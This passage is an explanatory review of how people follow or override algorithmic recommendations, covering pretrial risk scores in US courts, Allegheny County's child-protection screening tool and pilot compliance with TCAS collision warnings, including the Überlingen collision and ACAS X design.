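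Even when a manager's knowledge is accurate, a company may not want its software to learn from it. One manager asked on Slack, the company's messaging service, whether the algorithm understood that a tall, heavily built man was much better at "chasing" than a small woman of 67. The manager may have been right about the two people in question, but a model trained on many such assignments could keep older women out of the job, including those who do it well.

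## Risk scores in courts and child protection

A court can't test its overrides the way a retailer can. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail despite a recommendation to release him, nobody finds out whether he would have come back for his trial. But courts keep detailed records and often assign cases to judges almost at random, so researchers have learned a good deal about when judges deviate from an algorithm and what happens when they do.

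### What the judge receives

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant may go home before trial. The judge can release him on his promise to return, demand money bail, add conditions such as drug testing, or keep him in jail. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a common tool, used in more than 40 counties according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). It adds up points for nine risk factors, which do not include race or gender, using weights its designers took from 750,000 past cases. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, cites an earlier review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found AUC values of 0.64 to 0.73. This means that if one defendant went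 on to offend or miss court and another didn't, the tools would rank the first as riskier about 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

A score only predicts risk, so someone has to decide what to recommend at each level. With the PSA, local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the recommendations together (*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, 2022), so two counties can recommend different things for defendants with identical scores. The judge "may accept or modify or ignore" the result (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). A judge who overrides a recommendation may therefore think the prediction is wrong, or may accept it but think the county is too cautious.

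Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which estimated that a machine-learning model could reduce crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7 percent, or the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent. Those figures assume that the model's recommendations take effect, but in Kentucky many recommendations did not.

### Kentucky's drift

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. Under the version that took effect in March 2011, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the score and recommended that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

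Stevenson (2018) studied what followed in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By early 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

According to a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. Instead, it rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent. This increase is smaller than the 13-point figure partly because some defendants who no longer had to post bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

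The adherence rate θ among Kentucky's judges therefore changed over time. Anyone who assumed that the law's effect in its first months would last would have overestimated its effect in 2016 by a factor of more than two.

Fear of blame may be one reason judges deviate from recommendations. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the mistake is public, while a needless week in jail rarely makes the news. Albright argues that a recommendation to release shifts part of the blame for a bad outcome from the judge to whoever designed the recommendation. This can be tested in Kentucky, which is unusual because judges could already see risk levels before June 2011, when the law added recommendations. If recommendations matter only for the information they carry, adding them should not have changed judges' decisions.

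Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a lenient recommendation, with high-risk cases, which didn't. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 percent in the first group relative to the second. Some of this rise could have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the law required their use. Albright estimates that judges were already using the scores in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright attributes a rise of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation itself in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though their low risk was obvious without a score.

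The result shows that the wording on the page changes decisions even when the prediction stays the same. It is weaker evidence about blame, because Albright didn't observe blame directly and judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted. The data end in 2013, so they don't show how much of this effect remained after the drift.

### Deviations and race

A formula that leaves out race can still produce unequal results if judges follow it unequally. The gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates widened after Kentucky's law. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), an earlier paper by Albright found that this happened because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

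The first pattern can widen the gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black low-risk defendants, and its judges follow the lenient recommendation 80 percent of the time. A second county has 500 of each, and its judges follow it 60 percent of the time. Overall, 73 percent of the white defendants avoid money bail, but only 63 percent of the Black defendants do. An audit of any single judge would find no unequal treatment. The remedy would be to raise compliance in the second county.

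The second pattern concerns how individual judges treat defendants. A lenient recommendation helps Black defendants less because judges override it more often. This difference isn't proof of prejudice by itself, since judges also read about the alleged incident, and two defendants with the same score may have different cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report something similar from Virginia, where a tool recommends which offenders should avoid prison. Judges' departures from its advice were associated with longer sentences for Black offenders.

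### The trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the defendant's record only if the case number was even. Judges mainly chose between cash bail and release on a signature.

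In a trial of 1,891 cases, the judge's decision matched the risk-score recommendation 70 percent of the time when the judge had the printout. The trial found no significant change in how often the judge was strict with people who wouldn't have reoffended or lenient with people who did. This held for men and women and for white and non-white defendants.

The 70 percent adherence rate doesn't show how much influence the scores had, because a judge can agree with a recommendation by coincidence. Suppose the judge would have made the recommended decision in 65 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation. Then the recommendation changed the decision in only 5 of every 100 cases, or one in seven of the 35 in which the judge would otherwise have decided differently.

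Following the PSA's recommendations more often might not have helped either. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the trial, compared the recommendations with the decisions the judge made alone. The recommendations had a higher error rate, mainly because they called for cash bail when it wasn't needed.

One trial with a null result can't rule out a small benefit, especially when only one judge took part. Other evidence is more favourable to the tools but weaker. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37 percent lower with risk assessments, but its authors judged more than half the studies to be at serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects on bail and sentencing have so far been modest at most. They also find no sign that judges rely on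 the scores too heavily, which many lawyers had feared. In Virginia, as in Kentucky, the tool's influence declined over time.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether overrides improve decisions, using 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 percent of those recommendations and 12 percent of the recommendations to release. Out of every 100 defendants, judges detained about ten despite a recommendation to release and released about nine despite a recommendation to detain.

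Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because counting how many released defendants miss court or are arrested again would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people by choice. Suppose that a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 152 of them, or 19 percent, miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 800 defendants with the lowest scores would have produced 128 such cases, or 16 percent, the judge's choices raised the rate by three percentage points. A judge who prefers to release more people but ranks them as the algorithm does would show no difference.

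The figure of 128 is hard to establish because some of those 800 low scorers were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision determines whose outcome anyone can observe. The researchers could address it because judges worked rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge heard each case. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Their defendants resembled other judges' defendants, so the outcomes of the people they released give a good estimate of how the whole low-scoring group would have behaved. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers extrapolated from the trend across judges.

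On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants who looked similar in the data. They also had similar experience and politics, though the better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The groups differed in how they used information that the formula ignored. Judges generally decided before the hearing, so most of this information came from a written report, which included details such as homelessness and the pretrial officer's concerns. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more on demographic factors such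 as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

As at the car-parts retailer, banning all overrides would also prevent the good ones. But the court can't give more freedom to only the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them. Training looks more practical, since a court could teach every judge that an out-of-state address is a weak predictor of risk.

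These findings make it hard to defend a general rule about whether judges or algorithms should make the final decision. They don't contradict the findings from Dane County, because the mid-Atlantic city had developed its own algorithm and tested it on local defendants, and the two studies measured errors differently.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Courts rarely find out that a risk score was miscalculated, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, discovered miscalculated scores in its child-protection hotline tool and was unusually open about them. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate, which the county calls screening in. The worker has the caller's account and can look up the family in county records. Since August 2016, software has also condensed those records into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted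 risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the case is labelled a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

The tool changed which families the county investigated. Workers screened in about 45 percent of cases both before and after the county adopted it, but the rate among cases that met the mandatory threshold rose from 58 to 71 percent.

For a time, though, some of the scores were wrong because a fault made database queries return zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers screened in 66 percent of cases that displayed the mandatory label, but 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent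 of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 percent of the rest.

Suppose a neighbour reports a child left alone, and the family has had three earlier investigations. The tool's query for earlier investigations returns zero, so the screen shows a risk score of 12 instead of 19. The worker opens the family's file, sees the three investigations and sends someone out. She has corrected the error, perhaps without noticing it. She may never have compared the file with the score, and she might have done the same before the tool existed.

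The natural experiment is good evidence that these workers didn't follow the score blindly, even when rejecting it meant asking a supervisor. It doesn't show that people can generally tell when an algorithm is wrong. The workers still had the correct records and had learned the job without a score. Someone hired later, or given only the number, might do worse. The fault also didn't affect cases at random, since a false zero matters only for families with something in their records, and those cases may differ in other ways. Most cases with a mistaken mandatory label still went to investigation.

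It also doesn't show that the workers' judgment was better than the model's. The "correct" score is the same model's output with the right inputs, so agreeing with it may only mean that the worker read the same records. Outcomes after the investigations are a more independent check. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15 percent of the others. This suggests that workers were right to investigate the underestimated cases. But the comparison covers only the families they chose to investigate, which is the selective-labels problem again.

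De-Arteaga and colleagues did not find the racial difference in adherence seen in Kentucky. After the tool was introduced, screening-in rates for the highest-risk cases rose for both Black and white children, though slightly more for white children.

### Trials that change how judges respond

Deliberately showing hotline workers false scores would be unethical, but a court can randomise which cases come with a correct score. The design of such a trial may still affect its result. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the Dane County judge saw a score in only half of the cases. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore a tool that is missing from half the cases, but use it if it were always available.

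Raji and Liu define a judge's responsiveness as the probability that she follows a recommendation she would otherwise have rejected, and they model it in three ways. It may rise with the share of her cases that carry a score. It may fall as high-risk warnings accumulate, because she has limited capacity to act on them, like a nurse who gets too many sepsis alerts. Or it may fall as she sees the tool make mistakes.

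The first two can push a trial's result in opposite directions. Suppose a judge would use cash bail 30 percentage points more often if she followed every recommendation, so that the actual rise is 30 points times her responsiveness. In the first row below, her responsiveness is 20 percent plus 0.4 times the share of her cases with a score. In the second row, half of all scores are high, and her responsiveness is 50 percent minus 0.4 times the share of her cases with a high score.

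| | Responsiveness in a half-and-half trial | Rise in cash bail in the trial | Responsiveness when every case has a score | Rise when every case has a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gets used to the scores | 40% | 12 points | 60% | 18 points |
| Warnings wear the judge down | 40% | 12 points | 30% | 9 points |

Both trials show a rise of 12 points. If the county then adopts the tool for every case, the rise is 18 points in one and 9 in the other, and the county could not have known from the trial's result which to expect.

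Trust in risk scores is harder to predict in a court than in a hospital. A judge may learn months later that someone she released was arrested again, but she cannot learn whether someone she detained would have stayed out of trouble. As a result, most of the mistakes she sees make release look dangerous.

Imai and colleagues checked whether the score in one case affected the judge's decisions in others, and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that this check couldn't have detected the problem they describe, because it reshuffles the order in which cases carried scores but keeps the overall share at one half, and in their model that share is what matters. When they used the Dane County data to simulate other ways of assigning the scores, the estimated effect for non-white women changed by up to a factor of ten, while the estimate for white men barely changed. The simulations rely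 on assumed behaviour, so they show how misleading a trial could be without measuring the error in this one.

Their remedy is to randomise judges as well as cases. Some judges would always see a score and others never would, or different judges would see scores in different proportions of their cases. The comparison would then include any habits that form when a tool is always present. This design needs many judges, because with only a few, a difference between the groups might just reflect which judges were in each. The mid-Atlantic city could have used it, with about 60 judges on rotating shifts, but Dane County's trial had only one judge.

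## Collision warnings that pilots do not follow

When two airliners are about to collide, the warning system gives each crew half of a joint plan. A crew that overrides its half can make it dangerous for the other crew to obey, whereas a judge who overrides a risk score changes the outcome for one defendant.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence in case air traffic control fails, and all large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry it. It works as follows:

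1. Equipment on each aircraft tracks others nearby through their transponders and estimates when each will be closest.
2. If another aircraft may come too close, a traffic alert prompts the crew to look for it and prepare to act.
3. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb, climb". Advisories concern only vertical movement. A climb or descend advisory calls for at least 1,500 feet a minute, and "level off" calls for zero.
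4. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units exchange messages by radio so that when one issues a climb, the other issues a descent.
5. The software reassesses the encounter every second and may strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory.

On most aircraft TCAS can't move the controls, so the plan works only if the pilots carry it out.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 with a crew of two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone while technicians worked on the radar system. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a climb instruction to the Tupolev and a descent instruction to the Boeing.

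The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. But the controller, who couldn't see the advisories on his screen, repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed its own advisory and descended too. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, 36 seconds after the advisories began, and all 71 people died.

The controller had given the Boeing no instruction, so a crew that obeyed only him would have stayed level. The table shows what would have happened under each combination of choices.

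| | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Boeing follows the controller and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs** | They move apart | The Tupolev passes above |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | **Both descend and collide** | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |

Either source would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. In both mixed cases, one of the two crews obeys TCAS, so the adherence rate is 50 percent, but only one case ends in a collision. As with the nurses' shift swaps, the rate doesn't show which deviations are dangerous together.

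The Tupolev's crew had some reason to trust the controller, because the rules at the time were inconsistent about whether the controller or TCAS took priority. According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and national authorities responded to crews' inconsistent reactions by giving TCAS priority over controllers' instructions.

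Engineers also changed the software to handle encounters in which one crew disobeys. Version 7.0, which both aircraft at Überlingen carried, could reverse an advisory during an encounter. But EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) reports that it failed to do so if two aircraft moving in the same vertical direction stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. This could happen when one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller. Version 7.1 checks whether each aircraft is responding correctly. If one isn't, the software reverses the advisory for the crew that is obeying and gives the other crew an advisory that matches what it is already doing. At Überlingen, the Boeing would have received "climb, climb now". The reversal can occur only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest, because pilots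 need time to respond to each advisory.

Version 7.1 also changed an advisory that pilots often misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but the wording didn't make that clear, and some pilots climbed or descended faster. The new wording is "level off, level off".

### Nine million flight hours

Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), two EUROCONTROL specialists, later used radar to check how pilots respond to advisories. Aircraft transmit their advisories to radar stations on the ground, which record both what the pilots were told to do and how the aircraft then moved. *What's going on up there?* covers a year of data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, more than nine million flight hours. Crews received an advisory about once every 6,600 flight hours. Eight seconds after a first advisory, pilots had followed it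 in only 38 percent of cases.

The full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), corrects some of the counts and examines 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Pilots followed 38 percent of the advisories that the researchers could assess, responded too weakly to 24 percent and excessively to 5 percent. In the remaining 34 percent, the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the advisory.

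Most of the last figure comes from the way the researchers scored the responses. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS issues "level off". The standard assumption is that a pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity, which slows the climb by about 480 feet a minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the pilot has had three seconds to slow the climb, and the aircraft is still rising at about 650 feet a minute. The pilot therefore appears to be disobeying, despite having responded exactly as the designers expect.

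After other experts raised this problem, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second scoring method. Under this method, a pilot complies if the aircraft has reached the vertical speed that a prompt pilot could have achieved by then, with a tolerance of 300 feet a minute. The pilot in the example passes at any climb rate below about 950 feet a minute. Compliance at eight seconds rises to 55 percent, the share of opposite responses falls to 1 percent, and another 31 percent of responses are in the right direction but too weak. IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, a page from the airlines' trade association, recommends that airlines use this method to monitor their crews.

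Even by the more generous revised scoring, pilots were following just under a third of climb and descend advisories eight seconds after receiving them. By the original method, they were following only about a quarter.

### Why the rates disagree

*Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) found that pilots in the United States followed 56 percent of climb and descend advisories. It counted a response if the aircraft reached 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. The European study required 1,200 feet a minute (1,500 less its tolerance of 300). A climb of 600 feet a minute after a climb advisory therefore counts as compliant in the American study but as too weak in the European one.

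Surveys and incident reports give much higher rates. In EUROCONTROL's online survey of 3,800 pilots, 1,321 who had received advisories in the previous five years said how many they had received. Their answers add up to at least 2,048 advisories, and they did not follow an estimated 229 of them, or about 11 percent. IATA searched databases for keywords suggesting that pilots had not followed an advisory, and found even fewer cases.

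| Evidence | What counts as following | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Michalski and Drozdowski, original method | Required vertical speed after 8 seconds | 38% |
| Same method, advisories lasting at least 12 seconds | Required vertical speed after 12 seconds | 55% |
| Same researchers, revised method | Speed a prompt pilot could reach in 8 seconds | 55% |
| Londner and Moss, climbs and descents only | 400 feet a minute within 15 seconds | 56% |
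| EUROCONTROL's pilot survey | The pilot's own recollection | About 89% |
| IATA's keyword searches | No sign of a failure in the database | 96% worldwide, 99% in Europe |

The survey and the radar studies could both be accurate, because a pilot who climbs at half the required speed may sincerely remember obeying. But the survey also asked pilots to admit to breaking rules, and 28 percent of those who said they had failed to follow an advisory didn't say how many times. A keyword search can find only failures that somebody wrote down.

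Compliance also varied by type of flight. *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* (2021), an article in Airbus's safety magazine, Safety First, reports a compliance rate of 58.7 percent from the EUROCONTROL study, which matches the result for airlines alone under the revised method. The rate for business aircraft was 40 percent.

These rates exclude flights on which pilots couldn't receive an advisory. In two weeks of European airline data, 0.6 percent of 122,068 flights had TCAS set to give only traffic alerts, mostly by mistake as far as the researchers could tell. On another 1.4 percent, TCAS wasn't working. For collision avoidance, these flights are no better than flights whose crews ignore every advisory.

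### When pilots think they know better

Pilots who ignore an advisory have often seen the other aircraft. In the survey, this was the case for more than 70 percent of the advisories that pilots did not follow without a valid reason. American rules let pilots disregard an advisory once they have definitely identified the other aircraft and made sure it is a safe distance away. Many advisories are also unnecessary. In one American analysis cited by Londner and Moss, 51 percent occurred when aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, and another 12 percent during approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft routinely fly close together. As with sepsis alerts, frequent unnecessary warnings give people a reason to trust their own judgment.

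What pilots see can mislead them. EUROCONTROL describes a business jet crew who saw a small Cessna ahead while approaching an airport. They ignored a "climb" advisory and kept descending, without realising that the Cessna was descending too. The aircraft passed at the same altitude, a fifth of a nautical mile apart. If the crew had climbed, they would have cleared the Cessna by more than 250 feet. According to FlightGlobal, the international pilots' and controllers' associations also warn that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

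In another case, the crew of a regional jet had abandoned a landing when an Airbus A320 took off below them. TCAS instructed the regional jet to descend and the A320 to climb. The regional jet's pilot could see the A320 and thought it more dangerous to descend towards the ground, so he turned right instead and passed half a nautical mile behind it. He had relevant information about the terrain that others did not, but the A320's crew were climbing on the assumption that he would descend and had no way of knowing his plan.

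The radar data provide only limited evidence of how disobeying an advisory affects the distance between aircraft. In close encounters with a single descend advisory, aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically when pilots followed it (four cases), 295 feet when they responded too weakly (twelve cases) and 60 feet when they went the opposite way (two cases). When climbing aircraft received "level off" advisories, however, the distances were larger if pilots appeared to disobey. Most of those pilots had levelled off late, at the altitude that controllers had assigned them, and the other aircraft was at a different assigned altitude anyway.

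### Planning for a pilot who may not respond

TCAS selects and times its advisories on the assumption that the pilot will respond after five seconds with the standard acceleration. Its designers added many special rules for cases in which this doesn't happen. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer instead built uncertainty about the pilot's response into a Markov decision process in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (2011). This is an early example of the general approach in the next section.

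The state has seven parts. Three describe vertical movement: the other aircraft's relative altitude and the vertical speed of each aircraft. Three describe horizontal movement: the distance between the aircraft, their relative speed and the direction of their relative motion. The last part, the pilot's response, combines the displayed advisory with what the pilot is doing about it. For example, "climb/none" means that the display shows a climb advisory but the pilot hasn't reacted.

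The system tries to minimise the total of these costs:

- 1 for a near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically
- 0.01 for issuing a first advisory
- 0.009 for strengthening an advisory, and 0.01 for reversing it
- a tiny reward, 0.000001, for each step without an advisory

A first advisory therefore costs as much as a 1 percent chance of a near-collision, which discourages unnecessary ones. With k steps left before the aircraft are close horizontally, the expected cost of recommending r in state s is

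Jₖ(s, r) = C(s, r) + Σ T(s, r, s′) · min Jₖ₋₁(s′, r′).

C is the immediate cost. T is the probability that the next state will be s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The minimum is over the next recommendation r′. T accounts for how the pilot might respond. If the pilot may ignore "climb", T assigns some probability to states in which the aircraft hasn't climbed, and the plan includes what to recommend in those states.

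In the pilot model, a pilot has a 1 in 6 chance of responding at each one-second step, starting when the advisory appears. The average delay is five seconds, the same as in the standard assumption, but some pilots take much longer. Suppose a crew must begin to climb at least 15 seconds before the closest point. If every pilot responds after exactly five seconds, an advisory 20 seconds before that point is early enough. With random delays, the same advisory leaves the pilot six chances to respond in time, and the probability that he does is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67 percent. An advisory 30 seconds before the closest point leaves him 16 chances and raises the probability to about 95 percent. Uncertainty about when the pilot will respond is therefore a reason to warn earlier, although this also means warning about some encounters that would have resolved themselves.

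The advice also depends on what the pilot does when an advisory changes. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried two models of the pilot's response. In both, the pilot has a 1 in 4 chance each second of responding to the new advisory. In the simpler model, which has 13 pilot states, he abandons the old manoeuvre as soon as the advisory changes. In the other, which has 49, he continues the old manoeuvre until he responds to the new advisory.

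When a pilot is descending and a faster descent would be safer, strengthening the advisory is risky in the 13-state version, because he will probably stop descending for a moment. In the researchers' plotted example, where both aircraft start level, this version never strengthens the descent. In the 49-state version, he keeps descending while he takes in the new instruction, so strengthening can be worthwhile. But a reversal from descent to climb then has to cover more situations and allow more time, because he keeps descending until he reacts. What the pilot does before he responds affects the best advice as much as the adherence rate does.

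The system can't observe whether the pilot has decided to obey, so it assigns a probability to each possible pilot state and updates these probabilities from the aircraft's vertical speed using Bayes' rule. In one simulated encounter, the system advised a descent and strengthened the advisory two seconds later. Ten seconds after the pilot began to respond, it estimated a 95 percent probability that he was following the strengthened advisory. The aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS advised a descent six seconds later than this system did, and a near-collision followed.

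### What the simulations found

The researchers ran each system on half a million simulated encounters, with three kinds of pilot. The table gives near-collisions per 100,000 encounters.

| System designed for | Pilots respond exactly on time | Random delay, old manoeuvre abandoned | Random delay, old manoeuvre continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots who respond exactly on time | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
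| Random delay, old manoeuvre abandoned | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Random delay, old manoeuvre continued | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |

The system designed for punctual pilots does well with them, but its near-collisions rise by 142 percent with pilots from the 13-state model. The system designed for those pilots roughly halves that higher rate. With punctual pilots, it performs almost as well as the system designed for them, so planning for delay reduces safety only slightly. It issues advisories in 12.9 percent of encounters, compared with 11.5 percent for the system designed for punctual pilots and 47.5 percent for TCAS.

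These simulations paired an equipped aircraft with an unequipped one, so they didn't test the coordination that failed at Überlingen. They also left out sensor errors. More importantly, every simulated pilot responds if the advisory lasts long enough. The model therefore represents slow pilots better than it represents a pilot who has seen the other aircraft and decided not to climb.

The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored this research, and ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, uses the approach. In advance, engineers solve a decision process that treats pilot responses as uncertain. They store the expected penalties in tables, which the aircraft's computer reads in flight. Standards bodies published the specification for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018. Most airliners still fly with TCAS, so ACAS Xa must be able to coordinate with it.

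### Why an average rate understates the risk

A model of pilot delay can still treat every encounter alike. Londner and Moss used 80,955 American radar recordings from 2008 to 2016 to find out what makes a response more likely. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others, together with the probabilities that link them. Five features of an encounter directly predicted the pilot's response:

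- whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's current vertical direction
- whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways
- whether the advisory was to climb or to descend
- the horizontal distance between the aircraft
- the aircraft's vertical speed

Pilots followed 77 percent of descend advisories but 44 percent of climb advisories. They followed 29 percent of advisories that reversed their direction. The lowest rate, about 4 percent, was for climb advisories to aircraft descending towards parallel runways less than a nautical mile apart. Obeying would have meant abandoning the landing, and the pilots could often see the other aircraft.

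The highest rate, 99.98 percent, came from the same kind of approach when the advisory was "descend". These aircraft were already descending to land at 500 feet a minute or more, which met the study's definition of compliance before the pilots did anything. Their compliance is therefore no evidence that pilots would obey an unwelcome advisory. A judge's decision can likewise match a risk score by coincidence.

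Londner and Moss then simulated almost four million encounters in two ways. In one, every pilot had a 66 percent chance of responding. In the other, the chance depended on the encounter but still averaged 66 percent. Varying the chance raised the estimated risk of a near-collision by 21 percent when both aircraft had TCAS, and by 11 percent when only one did.

The same average compliance rate can lead to different risks. In an invented example, pilots face 500 mild encounters, of which 2 percent would end in a near-collision if the pilot did not respond, and 500 severe ones, of which 10 percent would. In this example, obeying the warning always prevents the near-collision.

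| | Compliance: mild | Compliance: severe | Near-collisions remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 66% | 66% | 3.4 + 17.0 = 20.4 |
| Rate depends on the encounter | 82% | 50% | 1.8 + 25.0 = 26.8 |

Average compliance is 66 percent in both rows, but there are 31 percent more near-collisions in the second because pilots respond least when a response matters most. If θ is the probability of compliance in an encounter and b is the benefit of complying, the average benefit obtained is

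E[θb] = E[θ] · E[b] + Cov(θ, b).

Multiplying the average compliance rate by the average benefit understates the risk because it leaves out the covariance between them, which is negative here: pilots tend to comply less when complying would help more. If pilots responded most reliably in the most dangerous encounters, the covariance would be positive and the same calculation would overstate the risk.

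The 21 percent may be too high. Some of the low response rates came from routine situations where pilots probably had the other aircraft in sight and could safely ignore the advisory. Londner and Moss applied those rates to simulated aircraft approaching head-on, and real pilots in that position might respond more often. The finding is still useful to designers. If a climb would be slightly safer than a descent if pilots obeyed, but pilots are much more likely to descend, the system should recommend the descent.

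### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus has developed an autopilot mode that can fly the response to a collision warning. A traffic alert arms the mode, and a resolution advisory activates it. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* (2022), an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the manoeuvre begins within three to five seconds, with an acceleration of 0.15 to 0.25 g. For a climb or descent, the autopilot aims for 200 feet a minute more than the advisory requires, so that the crew can easily see it working. Once the conflict is over, it guides the aircraft back towards the selected altitude. Pilots who prefer to fly by hand can follow guidance on their displays.

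The mode brings the response close to what TCAS was designed for. In Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's simulations, TCAS had 58 percent fewer near-collisions with pilots who responded on time than with those from the 13-state model. This suggests how much a reliable response could achieve without new collision-avoidance software, though the simulations didn't model the Airbus autopilot. A measured manoeuvre also reduces the risk of injuring passengers or setting off an advisory on a third aircraft. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, proposes extending the mode to all aircraft with TCAS.

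Crews seem willing to use the autopilot function. Airbus, which sells it, analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91 percent of encounters with an advisory. The figure does not measure whether separation improved.

Another Airbus function is designed to reduce unnecessary advisories. When a traffic alert sounds as an aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the autopilot slows the climb or descent earlier than usual, which can prevent a "level off" advisory. Such advisories made up 65 percent of those in the European radar study. Avoiding many of them might also make pilots take the rest more seriously, though nobody has reported testing that.

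All A350s and A380s have automatic response, but in September 2021 airlines had it switched on in only 33 percent of A330s and 31 percent of the A320 family. Some of the other aircraft had the equipment and only needed it activated. Crews can still disconnect the autopilot, and they need to be able to in cases like the regional jet's, where the pilot was worried about the ground. But a crew determined to follow a controller's instructions could still fly into the path of an aircraft whose autopilot was following TCAS.

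Pilots must also remain able to respond by hand, because the function can fail and many airlines fly aircraft both with and without it. Airbus recommends training them in both procedures, and training programmes recommend practice at least every three years. In EUROCONTROL's survey, almost two-thirds of pilots hadn't had an advisory in five years. If the autopilot handles most advisories, a pilot may first have to respond to a real one by hand when the automatic mode has failed.

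## Recommendations computed for partial compliance

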